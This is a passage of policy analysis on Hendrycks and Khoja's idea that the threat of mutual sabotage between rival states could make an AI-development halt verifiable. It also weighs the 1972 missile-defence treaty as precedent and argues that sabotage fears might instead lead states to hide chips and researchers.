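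Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a path towards such an agreement. They argue that wary rivals will not accept a halt unless they can detect and stop cheating, and that states will not build the means of verification without a strong reason, such as the danger of mutual sabotage. There is some precedent in the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defences, which deliberately left both countries vulnerable. But by then each had an arsenal that could survive a first strike, so neither had to fear that vulnerability would mean defeat.

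Threats of sabotage could just as easily make an agreement less likely. A government that expects an attack has good reason to scatter its chips, conceal its best researchers and keep foreign inspectors out, all of which would make a later ban harder to verify. Fear of sabotage might push the two countries towards inspections if they started exchanging information before either had hidden much. But if they first spent several years preparing for attacks, much of what inspectors needed to count would already be hidden.
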